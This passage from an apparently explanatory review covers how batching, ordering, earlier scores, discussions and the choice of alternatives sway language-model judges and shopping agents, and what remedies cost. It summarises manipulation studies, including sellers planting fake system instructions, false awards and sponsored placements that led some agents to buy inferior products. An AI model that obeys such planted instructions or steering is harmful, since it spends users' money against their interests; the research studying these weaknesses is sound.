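| GLM-4 | 8.0% | 13.9% | 16.1% |

On both the harm and short-answer tasks, moving an item to a new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the largest change from renaming labels, rewording the instruction or running the prompts one at a time.

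The effect of batching hardly showed in the model's agreement with human labels. Xie and Alanwar measured agreement by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen item that people labelled positive higher than a randomly chosen item they labelled negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010.

Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions, still 4.2 to 9.1 points above the same kind of baseline. Larger models changed fewer decisions in some cases. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 changed 5.9% of its decisions on science answers, about half the rate of its smaller relative, but Qwen3-32B changed 14.6% of its decisions on harm, close to Qwen3-8B's rate. None of these is a frontier model, and the strongest current judges may change fewer decisions.

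On star ratings, a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions about whether a review had at least four stars. The exact number of stars changed for 16–21% of reviews, but a review usually makes it obvious whether the customer was happy, so few of those changes crossed the four-star threshold. The other items in a batch therefore influence a decision most when the item being graded is ambiguous. The model's confidence only partly predicts which items those are. On harm and short answers, 6–21% of decisions changed even among items the model was at least 90% sure about when it saw them alone.

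Smaller batches don't help much. With five items in a prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those the model made on single items, compared with 12–23% with fifty items.

### Neighbours, order and place

The last two columns of the table have similar values, so most of the changes come from the order of the neighbours and the item's own position, not from which neighbours it has. To measure the effect of the choice of neighbours more precisely, Xie and Alanwar graded each batch in nine different orders. They attribute 11–22% of the variation in the models' underlying scores between random batches to the choice of neighbours. Batching therefore produces a large order effect and a smaller set effect, as defined in the first section.

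The order of the neighbours matters partly because the model writes its verdicts one after another. When an item was in the first slot, reordering the others changed 4.0% of decisions, compared with about 10–12% in later slots. When the model writes the first verdict, it has read every item but has no earlier verdicts to influence it.

Xie and Alanwar tested this by stopping models just before a verdict and editing what came before. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions. Replacing only the text of the other answers changed 9–26%. So both the other answers and the grades the models had just given affected their decisions. Lowering all the earlier verdicts by one level, where possible, changed 8–54% of decisions.

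A similar problem can arise with a single answer when the judge checks it against several criteria. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used medical and scientific answers to compare asking about each criterion separately with asking about all of them in one prompt. Asking about them together lowered accuracy, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, in seven of eight settings. A judge with 3 billion parameters also became more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those near the start and middle of the list. A 20-billion-parameter judge changed much less.

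### Why small shifts flip many decisions

A batch can change a fifth of decisions and leave AUROC almost unchanged. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a simple model in which each answer has an underlying score and the judge marks it correct if the score is above a fixed threshold. A new batch moves every score slightly up or down. This changes the decision only for answers whose scores were already about that close to the threshold, so the number of changed decisions is roughly proportional to the size of the typical move.

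Variance, the usual measure of variation, is proportional to the square of that size. If the batch accounts for 1% of the variance in scores, the typical move is a tenth of the overall spread, and a tenth is enough to affect a noticeable number of answers near the line. If the scores follow a bell curve and half of them are above the line, the share of decisions that differ between two random batches is

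$$F = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi},$$

where $D$ is the share of the variance that comes from the batch.

| Share of variance from the batch | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 14.4% |
| 20% | 20.5% |

On harm and short answers, the estimated share was between 6% and 24%. In the same model, the loss in AUROC is proportional to $D$, while the number of changed decisions is proportional to its square root. A batch effect can therefore lower AUROC only slightly and still change many grades. Halving the number of changed decisions requires cutting the variance from the batch to a quarter.

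### Stricter after an acceptance

Earlier verdicts sometimes shift later ones in a consistent direction. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* reports an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance.

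Part of this gap could arise even if the judge's earlier decisions didn't affect its later ones. Each proposal appears once in a list, so after the judge accepts a good one, the remaining proposals are slightly weaker on average. But with 30 proposals, this effect can explain at most 3.4 points of the 6.4-point gap, which is below the lower end of the gap's 95% interval (3.9 to 8.9 points).

The other two judges showed the same tendency in a statistical model that controls for each proposal's quality. It was strong in Claude Haiku 4.5, where an acceptance lowered the next proposal's log-odds of acceptance by about 1.06 nats, which would reduce a 60% chance to 34%. Acceptances two and three places earlier had smaller effects in the same direction.

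The judges' overall strictness also varied from list to list, even though every list contained the same proposals. For GPT-5.4-mini, the typical variation was about 1.1 nats. A proposal with a 60% chance in an average list would have about an 82% chance in a lenient one.

A funding panel with a limited budget has a reason to become stricter as it spends the money. It could also have a reason to judge each proposal against the rest. But neither reason justifies judging a proposal more harshly because the one just before it was good. A standard based on all 30 proposals would produce the same decisions whatever order the panel read them in.

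Xie and Alanwar cite research that found a similar habit in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, who tend to avoid long runs of the same decision. A language model might have learned this pattern from human writing, but the experiment doesn't show where it comes from.

### A score from an earlier round

Some systems have a model revise a text until a judge accepts it, and the judge may see the score from the previous round. This could cause anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical estimate was 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65.

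In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random between 0 and 3.99.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when shown this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Two of the Llama models hardly changed. The effect was weakest for code reviews, perhaps because a judge can check code against firmer standards, though the researchers didn't test this.

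The judges didn't know that the previous score was random, and a real score from another judge would be evidence about the text, although the text may have improved since that earlier attempt. If the judges were treating the score as evidence, a previous 1.0 should have lowered their scores more than a previous 3.9. But for one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average was about 4.4 whichever previous score it saw, compared with 4.8 when it knew only that the text was a revision and 5.0 with no added information. For a summary of relativity, however, each extra point in the previous score added about 0.27 to the new one.

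Kapetanovic and colleagues caution that the score may not be the cause, because the prompt that included it also gave the attempt number. GPT-4.1 might have reacted more to signs that the text had already failed than to the specific score. That would still be a mistake if its task was to score the text as it now stands.

Showing a model an earlier verdict is a particular problem when the model is meant to catch errors in that verdict. The researchers studied this with 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when it also saw the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of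 these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them.

As in the conformity experiments, the label was always wrong, so these figures don't show the net effect of giving a judge real labels, about half of which would have been right. By Bayes' rule, if the classifier is right half the time and its errors are split evenly between the other two categories, its label should double the odds of that category against either of the others. This is enough to decide a close case but not to overturn a confident judgement. The company could make this adjustment itself after getting an independent second opinion. Once GPT-4.1 has seen the first label, nobody can tell how much of its agreement is independent.

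### Judges that see a discussion

When several models discuss a question before one of them answers, a judge may see the discussion along with the final answer. The discussion can change the answer, as an earlier section described. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, isolated its effect on the judge by having each judge rate the same answer with and without the discussion.

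The questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, came from three benchmarks. A model answered each in one to three sentences, read the views of six simulated people, and answered again. The six people all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly divided. Six judges then rated the final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the correct answer.

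On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the judge Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when it saw a group that was right and lower ones when it saw a group that was wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no tendency either way. The fitted statistical model estimates that if an answer had a 50% chance of getting at least a 4 without the judge seeing the discussion, seeing six correct views would raise that chance to 65% with Mistral and lower it to 42% with Gemma. Six wrong views would lower it to 35% with Mistral and raise it to 58% with Gemma.

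The results don't establish that Mistral used the discussion well and Gemma used it badly. Mistral may have recognised which groups were right, or it may have just rewarded answers that agreed with the group. Even when all six people gave the wrong answer, most models stuck to a different one, so a judge that penalised disagreement would also have given lower ratings in those cases. Gemma may have rated a correct answer more highly because it looked good beside six wrong ones. Guerra and colleagues point out that their measure captures how a judge responds to the discussion but not whether it follows the group.

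The direction of a judge's error matters when someone uses the judge to measure how much a discussion helps or harms. The answers really were worse after wrong views than after correct ones. A judge like Mistral makes this difference look larger and one like Gemma makes it look smaller, so averaging the two judges' results could hide both errors.

#### When the extra context helps

Guerra and colleagues accept that a discussion can help a judge assess an answer. They had the four open judges rate answers that the benchmarks list as correct or wrong, and the results show that such help would be useful.

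| | Judge doesn't see the correct answer | Judge sees the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

When the judges weren't shown the correct answer, they gave more than a quarter of the correct answers a 3 or lower. They also agreed little with one another on the models' answers, scoring 0.235 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Showing them the correct answer more than doubled the gap between their scores for right and wrong answers. But this was an easy test, because the correct answer they rated was identical to the one they were shown, so they only had to match the two.

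A reference answer is also extra material in the prompt, but unlike a discussion, it has been checked. A discussion might contain a sound argument that the judge would have missed, or independent answers that count as evidence, but it might just as easily repeat a popular mistake six times. To find out whether a discussion helps, we could show it to judges while they rate answers of known quality, and see whether the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers grows. Guerra and colleagues didn't run this version of the experiment. Until someone does, a changed rating shows that the discussion affected the judge, but not that it made the judge more accurate.

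What the judge should grade also depends on the task. If the user wants to know how well a group of models worked together, and not just whether the final answer is true, the judge should grade the discussion as well as the answer.

### Fairness to the person graded

Suppose a model marks 100 students' answers as correct or not, in two different sets of random batches, and gets 75 right each time. If 17 of its 25 errors are the same both times, another 8 students get a wrong mark only in the first set and a different 8 only in the second. Sixteen marks have changed, but accuracy is identical. In general, if $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two error rates and $e_{AB}$ is the share of items that are wrong both times, the share of decisions that differ is

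$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}.$$

With 75% accuracy both times, anywhere from none to half of the decisions could differ.

AUROC is even less informative about individual decisions, because it depends only on how the model ranks items, not on the cutoff for flagging them. When Gemma-4 judged comments in batches instead of alone, its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. But the share of comments it flagged as harmful fell from 49% to 31%, a drop that the people who wrote the comments and the people they were aimed at would notice.

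Accuracy is a reasonable test for some purposes. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that describes batches of 25 to 100 items as safe for labelling social science data, because most current models lost less than two points of accuracy. A researcher estimating how common abuse is can tolerate errors that cancel out, but a student who is graded too low isn't helped when another student is graded too high.

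Giving every student the same chance of a favourable batch doesn't make random batching fair. Lotteries are for sharing something scarce among people with equal claims, but correct marks aren't scarce, and students' claims to them depend on what they wrote. Batches also aren't random in practice. A school might grade one class at a time, or a platform might group comments by subject, and the same people could keep ending up in unfavourable batches. Xie and Alanwar found signs that such grouping matters when they tested Jev on Chinese video comments and similar datasets. On two public test sets, grouping comments by topic instead of by their order in the file changed 6.7% and 8.7% of decisions, more than rewording the rubric did.

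Grading an answer alone keeps other students' answers from affecting its grade, but that grade isn't necessarily the right one. If students could have their science answers regraded alone, the five smaller models would change 11–20% of the decisions, and the new decisions wouldn't always be better. For some models, when the single-item verdict differed from the usual batch verdict, the human label matched the batch verdict more often. Even a majority vote over fifteen batches disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8–18% of items across harm and short answers.

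Human examiners are inconsistent too, and a school that replaced tired teachers with a model that grades essays in batches might not make its grading any less fair. But unlike a teacher, who can't forget the previous essay, a model starts each new prompt without having seen it, so its grade depends on other students' work only if someone chose to put that work in the same prompt.

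## How choosing the alternatives can steer the answer

Whoever chooses the alternatives in a prompt may have a stake in the model's answer. A supplier wants an assistant to recommend its laptop, and an online marketplace earns more from some sales than from others. They may be able to get the answer they want just by controlling which alternatives the model sees, without lying to it or hiding an instruction in the text.

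Whoever chooses the alternatives can steer the answer in four simple ways: by adding copies of the favoured option, adding a plainly worse option, repeating the favoured answer, or leaving out the strongest rival.

### Adding copies

Suppose a supplier lists the same laptop $n$ times in slightly different words, alongside one rival. If each copy has strength 1 and the rival has strength $s$, Luce's rule gives

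$$P(\text{rival}) = \frac{s}{s+n}.$$

A rival of equal strength is left with $1/(n+1)$.

| Copies of the favoured option | Equally strong rival | Rival three times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% |
| 4 | 20% | 43% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% |

Adding copies helps the supplier only if the model picks at random in proportion to its probabilities. With nine copies listed, the stronger rival has a 25% probability and each copy has about 8%, so software that acts on the most probable option still picks the rival. Copies can even hurt the supplier in that case by splitting one option's probability, as with the three buses.

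The effect of adding paraphrases of a wrong label varies by model. Rajput and colleagues added one paraphrase and measured the change in the odds of the correct label against both wrong wordings combined. If the correct and wrong labels started at 50% each, the average shifts they measured would leave the correct label with 47% in Jev, 39% in Qwen3.5-4B-Base and 36% in Kev-4B. Luce's rule predicts 33%, while a model unaffected by duplicates would stay at 50%. They added only one paraphrase at a time, so the effect of nine is an inference.

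*Agent Bazaar* (2026) offers a rougher test, in a market where twelve simulated sellers offered used cars to twelve AI buyers and one owner secretly controlled some of the sellers. The owner earned less than 5% of the revenue when it controlled three sellers and 10–17% when it controlled nine. That is far below its share of the sellers, partly because buyers turned down more offers as suspicious listings multiplied. But the owner also lied about the cars' quality, which gave the buyers a reason to be suspicious, so honest duplicates might do better.

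### Adding a worse option

The hiring experiments described earlier showed that a slightly weaker candidate can help the one who beats them. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that this gives applicants a reason to submit a second, inferior CV under another name. That would be a lie, but a recruitment agency could get the same result honestly by choosing which of its real candidates to put forward together.

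A decoy may still steer the answer even if it can't be selected. Valkanova and Yordanov also tested candidates who were better than the target but lacked the work permit the job required. These candidates tended to raise the target's chances too, though less consistently than inferior candidates did.

The direct evidence on products is old. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) asked language models to choose between brands with different prices and quality, then added a brand that was worse than one of them in both respects. According to Valkanova and Yordanov's summary, the models showed the attraction effect. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) includes decoys in a simulation of AI shopping, but it takes the effect from the 2023 paper rather than measuring it again. The larger shopping experiments discussed below mainly vary wording, prices and positions. Any claim that a decoy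 listing would sway a current shopping agent is therefore an inference from results on older models and on hiring.

When someone builds a decoy to steer a choice, the chooser has little justification for letting it affect the decision. As the discussion of noisy judgement showed, an option's being better than such a decoy is no evidence of its quality.

### Repeating one answer

Unlike copying an option, repeating an answer doesn't give the model more to pick from. If it sways the model at all, it does so by looking like evidence. In the small open models Hu and Qu tested, one unattributed line stating the answer had at least as much effect as six, so someone who wants to steer such a model only needs to mention the answer once.

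*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found something similar with products. Five models had to choose a product by a stated rule with one correct answer, and some prompts also contained a review of features the rule didn't mention. Reviewing the inferior product instead of the best one raised the inferior product's probability by about 17 percentage points. Changing a review from criticism to praise raised the reviewed product's probability by only 2 points. All five models favoured the inferior product more after reading criticism of it than after reading no review.

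A mention can be a reasonable clue when the request is vague, since people tend to mention what they are considering. But that doesn't explain these results, because the reviews had a larger effect on products that failed one of the user's requirements (13.5 points) than on products that qualified but cost more (8.1 points).

### Leaving out the strongest rival

Leaving out an option can steer even a perfectly consistent chooser. If three options have strengths 6, 3 and 1, Luce's rule gives the second a 30% chance of being chosen, which rises to 75% when the first is removed. A chooser that always takes the best option switches from the first to the second. Neither change violates any consistency condition, so satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) or alpha doesn't prevent this kind of steering. When the model has to choose from the list, no experiment is needed to confirm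 that omission can steer it.

A seller or marketplace can steer a choice without removing any of the alternatives. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces and gave AI agents shopping requests for which exactly one product was best. They ran each task in a neutral shop and in one that promoted other products, with the same catalogue and prices. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in the shops that promoted other products.

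The largest catalogue had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. In the neutral shop, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs. In the shop that promoted other products, the best product was still for sale on a later page, but the model did not buy it in any of the 50 runs. Each time, it stopped at the first page and bought something acceptable.

In a smaller shop, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Its position therefore affected how they judged it as well as whether they looked at it.

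Adding options can also make a model miss the best one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had AI assistants order from simulated restaurants. When a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they saw.

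### How far to discount a selected set

A reader who suspects that the alternatives were chosen selectively can allow for it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under some conditions, hiding information is useless. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that the argument depends on the listener being "no fool". Consider a seller who knows a product's quality, from 1 to 10, and can either prove it or stay silent. If buyers assume that silent sellers are average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or more will offer proof. The silent ones then average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 offer proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only sellers with a 1 are silent, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller's product is of the lowest quality.

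*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses how unravelling can fail when the buyer has only a few possible actions. If a buyer will accept any product with an expected quality of at least 5, and silent sellers' products have an expected quality of 5.5, no seller needs to prove anything to make the sale.

It also fails when the reader doesn't know how much evidence the sender has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a trader who hides early losses by pretending to have a shorter record. A model is usually in the same position as the trader's clients, since a prompt with two drafts rarely reveals how many others existed.

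The size of the pool matters a great deal. Say a good laptop gets a favourable review 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, and that the two kinds of laptop are equally common. A seller has room to show two reviews and shows two favourable ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the laptop is good should be multiplied by

$$\frac{P(\text{at least 2 of } n \text{ favourable} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{at least 2 of } n \text{ favourable} \mid \text{bad})},$$

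where $n$ is the number of reviews the seller could choose from.

| Reviews to choose from | Probability that the laptop is good |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 51% |

Almost any laptop with ten reviews has two good ones, so two good reviews picked from the ten are almost no evidence that the laptop is good. A reader who still put the probability at 80% would have what *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls a naive belief, which depends on the evidence shown but not on how the sender chose it.

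If the seller shows only one favourable review when there was room for two, the reader should infer that the seller has no second favourable review. The probability that the laptop is good then falls to 40% if the seller had two reviews, and to nearly zero if the seller had ten. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies both selection (choosing which evidence to show) and concealment (showing less than one could). Its laboratory experiment confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

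Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that selected evidence can be more informative than a random sample if the reader expects the selection and the errors follow a bell curve. The best of ten such measurements is too high on average, but it varies about 40% less than a single measurement. A reader who knows it is the best of ten can subtract the expected excess and get a more precise estimate.

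People don't always make these corrections. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders could reveal one or two attributes of a product. Senders expected that revealing only one would make readers suspicious about the other, but readers didn't become more sceptical. We don't yet know whether models do better, because the shopping experiments don't vary the information an agent has about how the list was chosen.

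The same discount applies to comparisons between options. A draft that beats two others picked at random is probably better than average. If its author searched through nine other drafts for two that it beats, the result shows only that it isn't among the worst two of the ten. To judge how much a comparison shows, a model would need to know how many alternatives there were, who picked these ones and why, and whether any are copies. One sentence from the user, such as "I got five quotes and these are the two cheapest", would supply most of that information.

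### Changing a description or changing the set

Most sellers control only their own listings, and most shopping experiments study how sellers can use that control. These experiments keep the products the same and change how one is described, so they measure the effect of persuasion, not the effect of which alternatives are shown.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) showed 17 models pairs of products and added a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of them. With the products' real prices and ratings, the added sentence raised the chance of choosing that product by 37 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 13 for GPT-5 and 10 for a group of 30 people. When the researchers made the prices and ratings equal, the effect rose to 56 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53 for GPT-5. Using a weak clue to break a tie is sensible, and some of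 the added sentences offered something useful, like free shipping. The effect also nearly disappeared when the prompt said that the user distrusted expert recommendations.

Once a model picks the product every time, its choice rate can't show how much a sentence is worth. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) therefore raised the product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows how much more a pair of headphones could cost with each sentence and still be chosen half the time, for four models that almost always choose the cheaper of two identical products.

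| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Top seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% | 0.3% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |

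Buecheler and colleagues stipulated that every sentence was true. Sales figures and expert opinions are information, so it may be reasonable to pay more for a product that comes with them. The result in the last row is harder to defend, because both products come with the same fact, yet GPT-4o would pay 22% more for one wording than for the other.

These gains may not last if every seller makes the same change. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), an expert endorsement helped a brand as much as an extra 0.17 rating points would. The benefit almost disappeared when all brands added an endorsement, but brands that didn't add one while others did got no recommendations.

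False claims work less well on stronger models. Bansal and colleagues let restaurants invent awards, reviews and food-poisoning scares, or insert fake system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent their money to the dishonest restaurant. But every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60–100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. Accepting the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but an agent that doesn't wait can't find out whether they are. A restaurant can therefore win such an agent's order by replying faster, even if its false claims don't work.

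In Li and colleagues' tests, too, controlling what an agent saw first affected its choices more than persuasion did. GPT-5.6 Sol, on low reasoning effort, always bought the best product in the neutral version of their general shop. Sponsored placement alone cut this to 63%, biased search rankings to 75%, and delaying part of the price until later in the purchase to 83%. Discount labels, scarcity warnings, trust badges and the other two techniques each lowered it by 10 points or less. With high reasoning effort and all eight techniques together, the model still bought the best product 90% of the time in that shop, which had about 70 products per task. When there were 2,112 products, the same model at the same effort never found the best one. More reasoning seems to help an agent compare the products it has found, but it doesn't ensure that the agent keeps looking.

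### The user who pastes in only the drafts they like

Users select alternatives too. Someone might write five resignation letters, paste in the two they like and ask which is better. The assistant would be wrong to assume the worst about the other three, as a buyer reasonably does when a seller stays silent, because the user normally wants good advice and gains nothing by fooling it. The user may have dropped those letters for reasons the assistant can't see, such as a tone that doesn't sound like them, and this kind of selection helps the assistant. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that even a firm and its customers can both benefit when the firm picks what to reveal.

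So the assistant should usually accept the selection and compare the two drafts. It should call B the better of the two, and call it the letter to send only if B is also good enough by itself. This adds a few words and doesn't accuse the user of anything.

The assistant should interrupt to name a missing option when it can think of one that would serve the user's own aim much better. If both draft letters give up a bonus that the user would receive by leaving two weeks later, the assistant should mention a later leaving date, even though neither draft includes it. It shouldn't routinely ask about discarded drafts, since most users would find that tiresome and few would learn anything.

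The choice of alternatives matters more when somebody else will rely on the answer. Suppose a manager pastes in two of five applications, asks which candidate is stronger, and plans to tell the hiring committee that the AI chose the manager's favourite. The committee would want to know about the other three. The assistant can still compare the two, but it should state that it has seen only two applications and ask how the manager picked them. The manager could still delete that statement, but the assistant won't have presented a choice between two applicants as a choice among all five.

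Sometimes the assistant picks the alternatives and the user chooses among them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that an honest shortlist can then do harm. The model assumes that shoppers give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out in a comparison. Suppose product A is worth £100 to a customer and costs £60, B is worth £80 and costs £42, and C is worth £30 and costs £20. The customer would gain £40 from A, £38 from B and £10 from C. Next to C, A costs £40 more but is worth £70 more, so the customer buys A.

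An assistant that correctly recommends the two best products shows the customer A and B. When the customer sees only these two, A's price stands out, because A costs £18 more than B and is worth only £20 more. If that leads the customer to count only 70% of the difference in quality, the extra £20 feels like £14, so they buy B and end up £2 worse off than if they had bought A. In Guo and colleagues' model, some customers lose out this way even when A has become cheaper. The assistant could avoid the loss here by recommending only A, or by telling the customer that A's extra quality is worth the extra £18.

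## Ways to limit the dependence and what they cost

People who run a model may not control which laptops or drafts it receives, but they can control how it processes them. They can have it evaluate each item alone, make an initial judgment before it sees the rest, or evaluate the same items in many arrangements. Developers can also change the model itself. Each of these remedies can remove useful information along with the unwanted influence, so any loss in accuracy matters as much as the gain in stability.

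### Scoring each option alone

The most direct remedy is to ask about one option at a time. Rajput and colleagues tried this with Jev, asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Adding options then changed the log-odds between two labels by less than 0.02 nats, compared with 0.20–0.52 when Jev chose from the list. But when they took the label with the highest yes-probability as the answer, accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points on average. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69.3%, versus 84.9% when choosing from the list. Ties between labels explain little of the gap.

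The experiment doesn't show why comparing the labels helped, but a likely reason is that they overlap. If a customer is waiting for a new card, a model that judges each label separately could reasonably say yes to both "card not arrived" and "card delivery date". It has to compare the two to determine which fits better.

The chance of a wrong answer also grows with the length of the list. Suppose every score contains random error, and the correct label's true score is three standard deviations of that error above each wrong label's. The correct label then outscores any one wrong label 98% of the time, but in a list of 128 it outscores all 127 wrong labels only about 65% of the time. Jev's accuracy hardly fell when it chose from 128 labels, so seeing the labels together seems to help it tell close labels apart.

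Separate scores are still useful. They don't have to add up to 100%, so they can all be low when no option fits. Rajput and colleagues recommend having the model choose from the list to get an answer, and asking it yes-or-no questions to get scores that are comparable between lists. They also suggest ways to combine the two, such as using the separate scores to break near-ties, but haven't tested them.

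### Answering before looking

A model that has to check somebody's answer can work out its own first. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics problems with a judge that had no answer key. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the solution, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking, it accepted 1.2%, even though the answer being checked was still in the prompt.

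Zhou derives a limit on such errors. If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of wrong acceptances therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge told to recompute had a rate of 71.9%, which means it was taking its answer from the prompt.

The same rule makes the judge reject a correct answer whenever its own answer is wrong. A judge that can solve only 40% of a set of hard problems would reject about 60% of the correct answers to them, even if the working is clear. The method also needs questions with one checkable answer, which rules out most letters and essays.

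A model that keeps its first answer also can't benefit from the candidates. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, reading four candidate solutions beat solving the problem afresh by 29 points when at least two were correct. But if the model can revise freely after reading, its answer again depends on which candidates it was shown. Hu and Qu's models had all answered first, and they still abandoned two thirds of their correct answers after reading the same wrong answer six times. The first answer therefore needs some protection. For example, software could keep it unless the model finds a specific error in it, or could weigh both answers by Bayes' rule.

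For grading, Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge rate an answer first without the surrounding discussion and then with it, and report whether the rating changes. This takes two ratings instead of one and doesn't show which is more accurate, but it separates the effect of the discussion from the quality of the answer.

If the extra material is irrelevant, leaving it out does no harm and is safer than telling the judge to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning on one numerical task, and neither made the judge less sensitive to information about an earlier attempt.

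#### Assessing separately, then comparing

Jeong and colleagues combine separate and joint judging in a method called PREPAIR. The judge first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other. It then sees both answers with both assessments and picks the better answer. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people on adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks impressive, and on ordinary pairs.

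| Judge | Adversarial: compared directly | Adversarial: PREPAIR | Ordinary: compared directly | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.1% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

On adversarial pairs, PREPAIR helped the weakest judge most and made almost no difference to GPT-4o, so it may do little for current judges on such pairs. On ordinary pairs, it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 by about three points. For the three weaker judges, most of the benefit came from hiding the other answer. When they wrote the same kind of assessments while seeing both answers, their accuracy on adversarial pairs rose by less than two points.

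The method takes three calls for a single comparison, but the judge can reuse its assessment of each answer, so comparing ten answers in all 45 pairs requires only ten extra calls.

### Averaging over arrangements

When several items share a prompt, a common remedy is to shuffle them, judge them again and take a majority vote. Xie and Alanwar measured how many of the differences between two random batches remain after such voting.

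| Orderings of each batch | Changed decisions that remain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

Nine orderings cost nine times as much and still leave more than half of the changes. Part of the reason is that the choice of neighbours, which accounts for about 17% of the variance between batches, stays the same in every ordering. The other 83% shrinks in proportion to the number of orderings, so averaging the scores from nine orderings would leave

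$$0.17 + \frac{0.83}{9} \approx 0.26$$

of the variance. Since changed decisions follow the square root of the variance, about half of them should remain ($\sqrt{0.26} \approx 0.51$).

But the choice of neighbours is only part of the explanation. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, a vote over nine orderings would leave 42–45% of the changes even if the neighbours had no effect, because random variation shrinks slowly with repetition and a majority vote ignores how close each verdict was.

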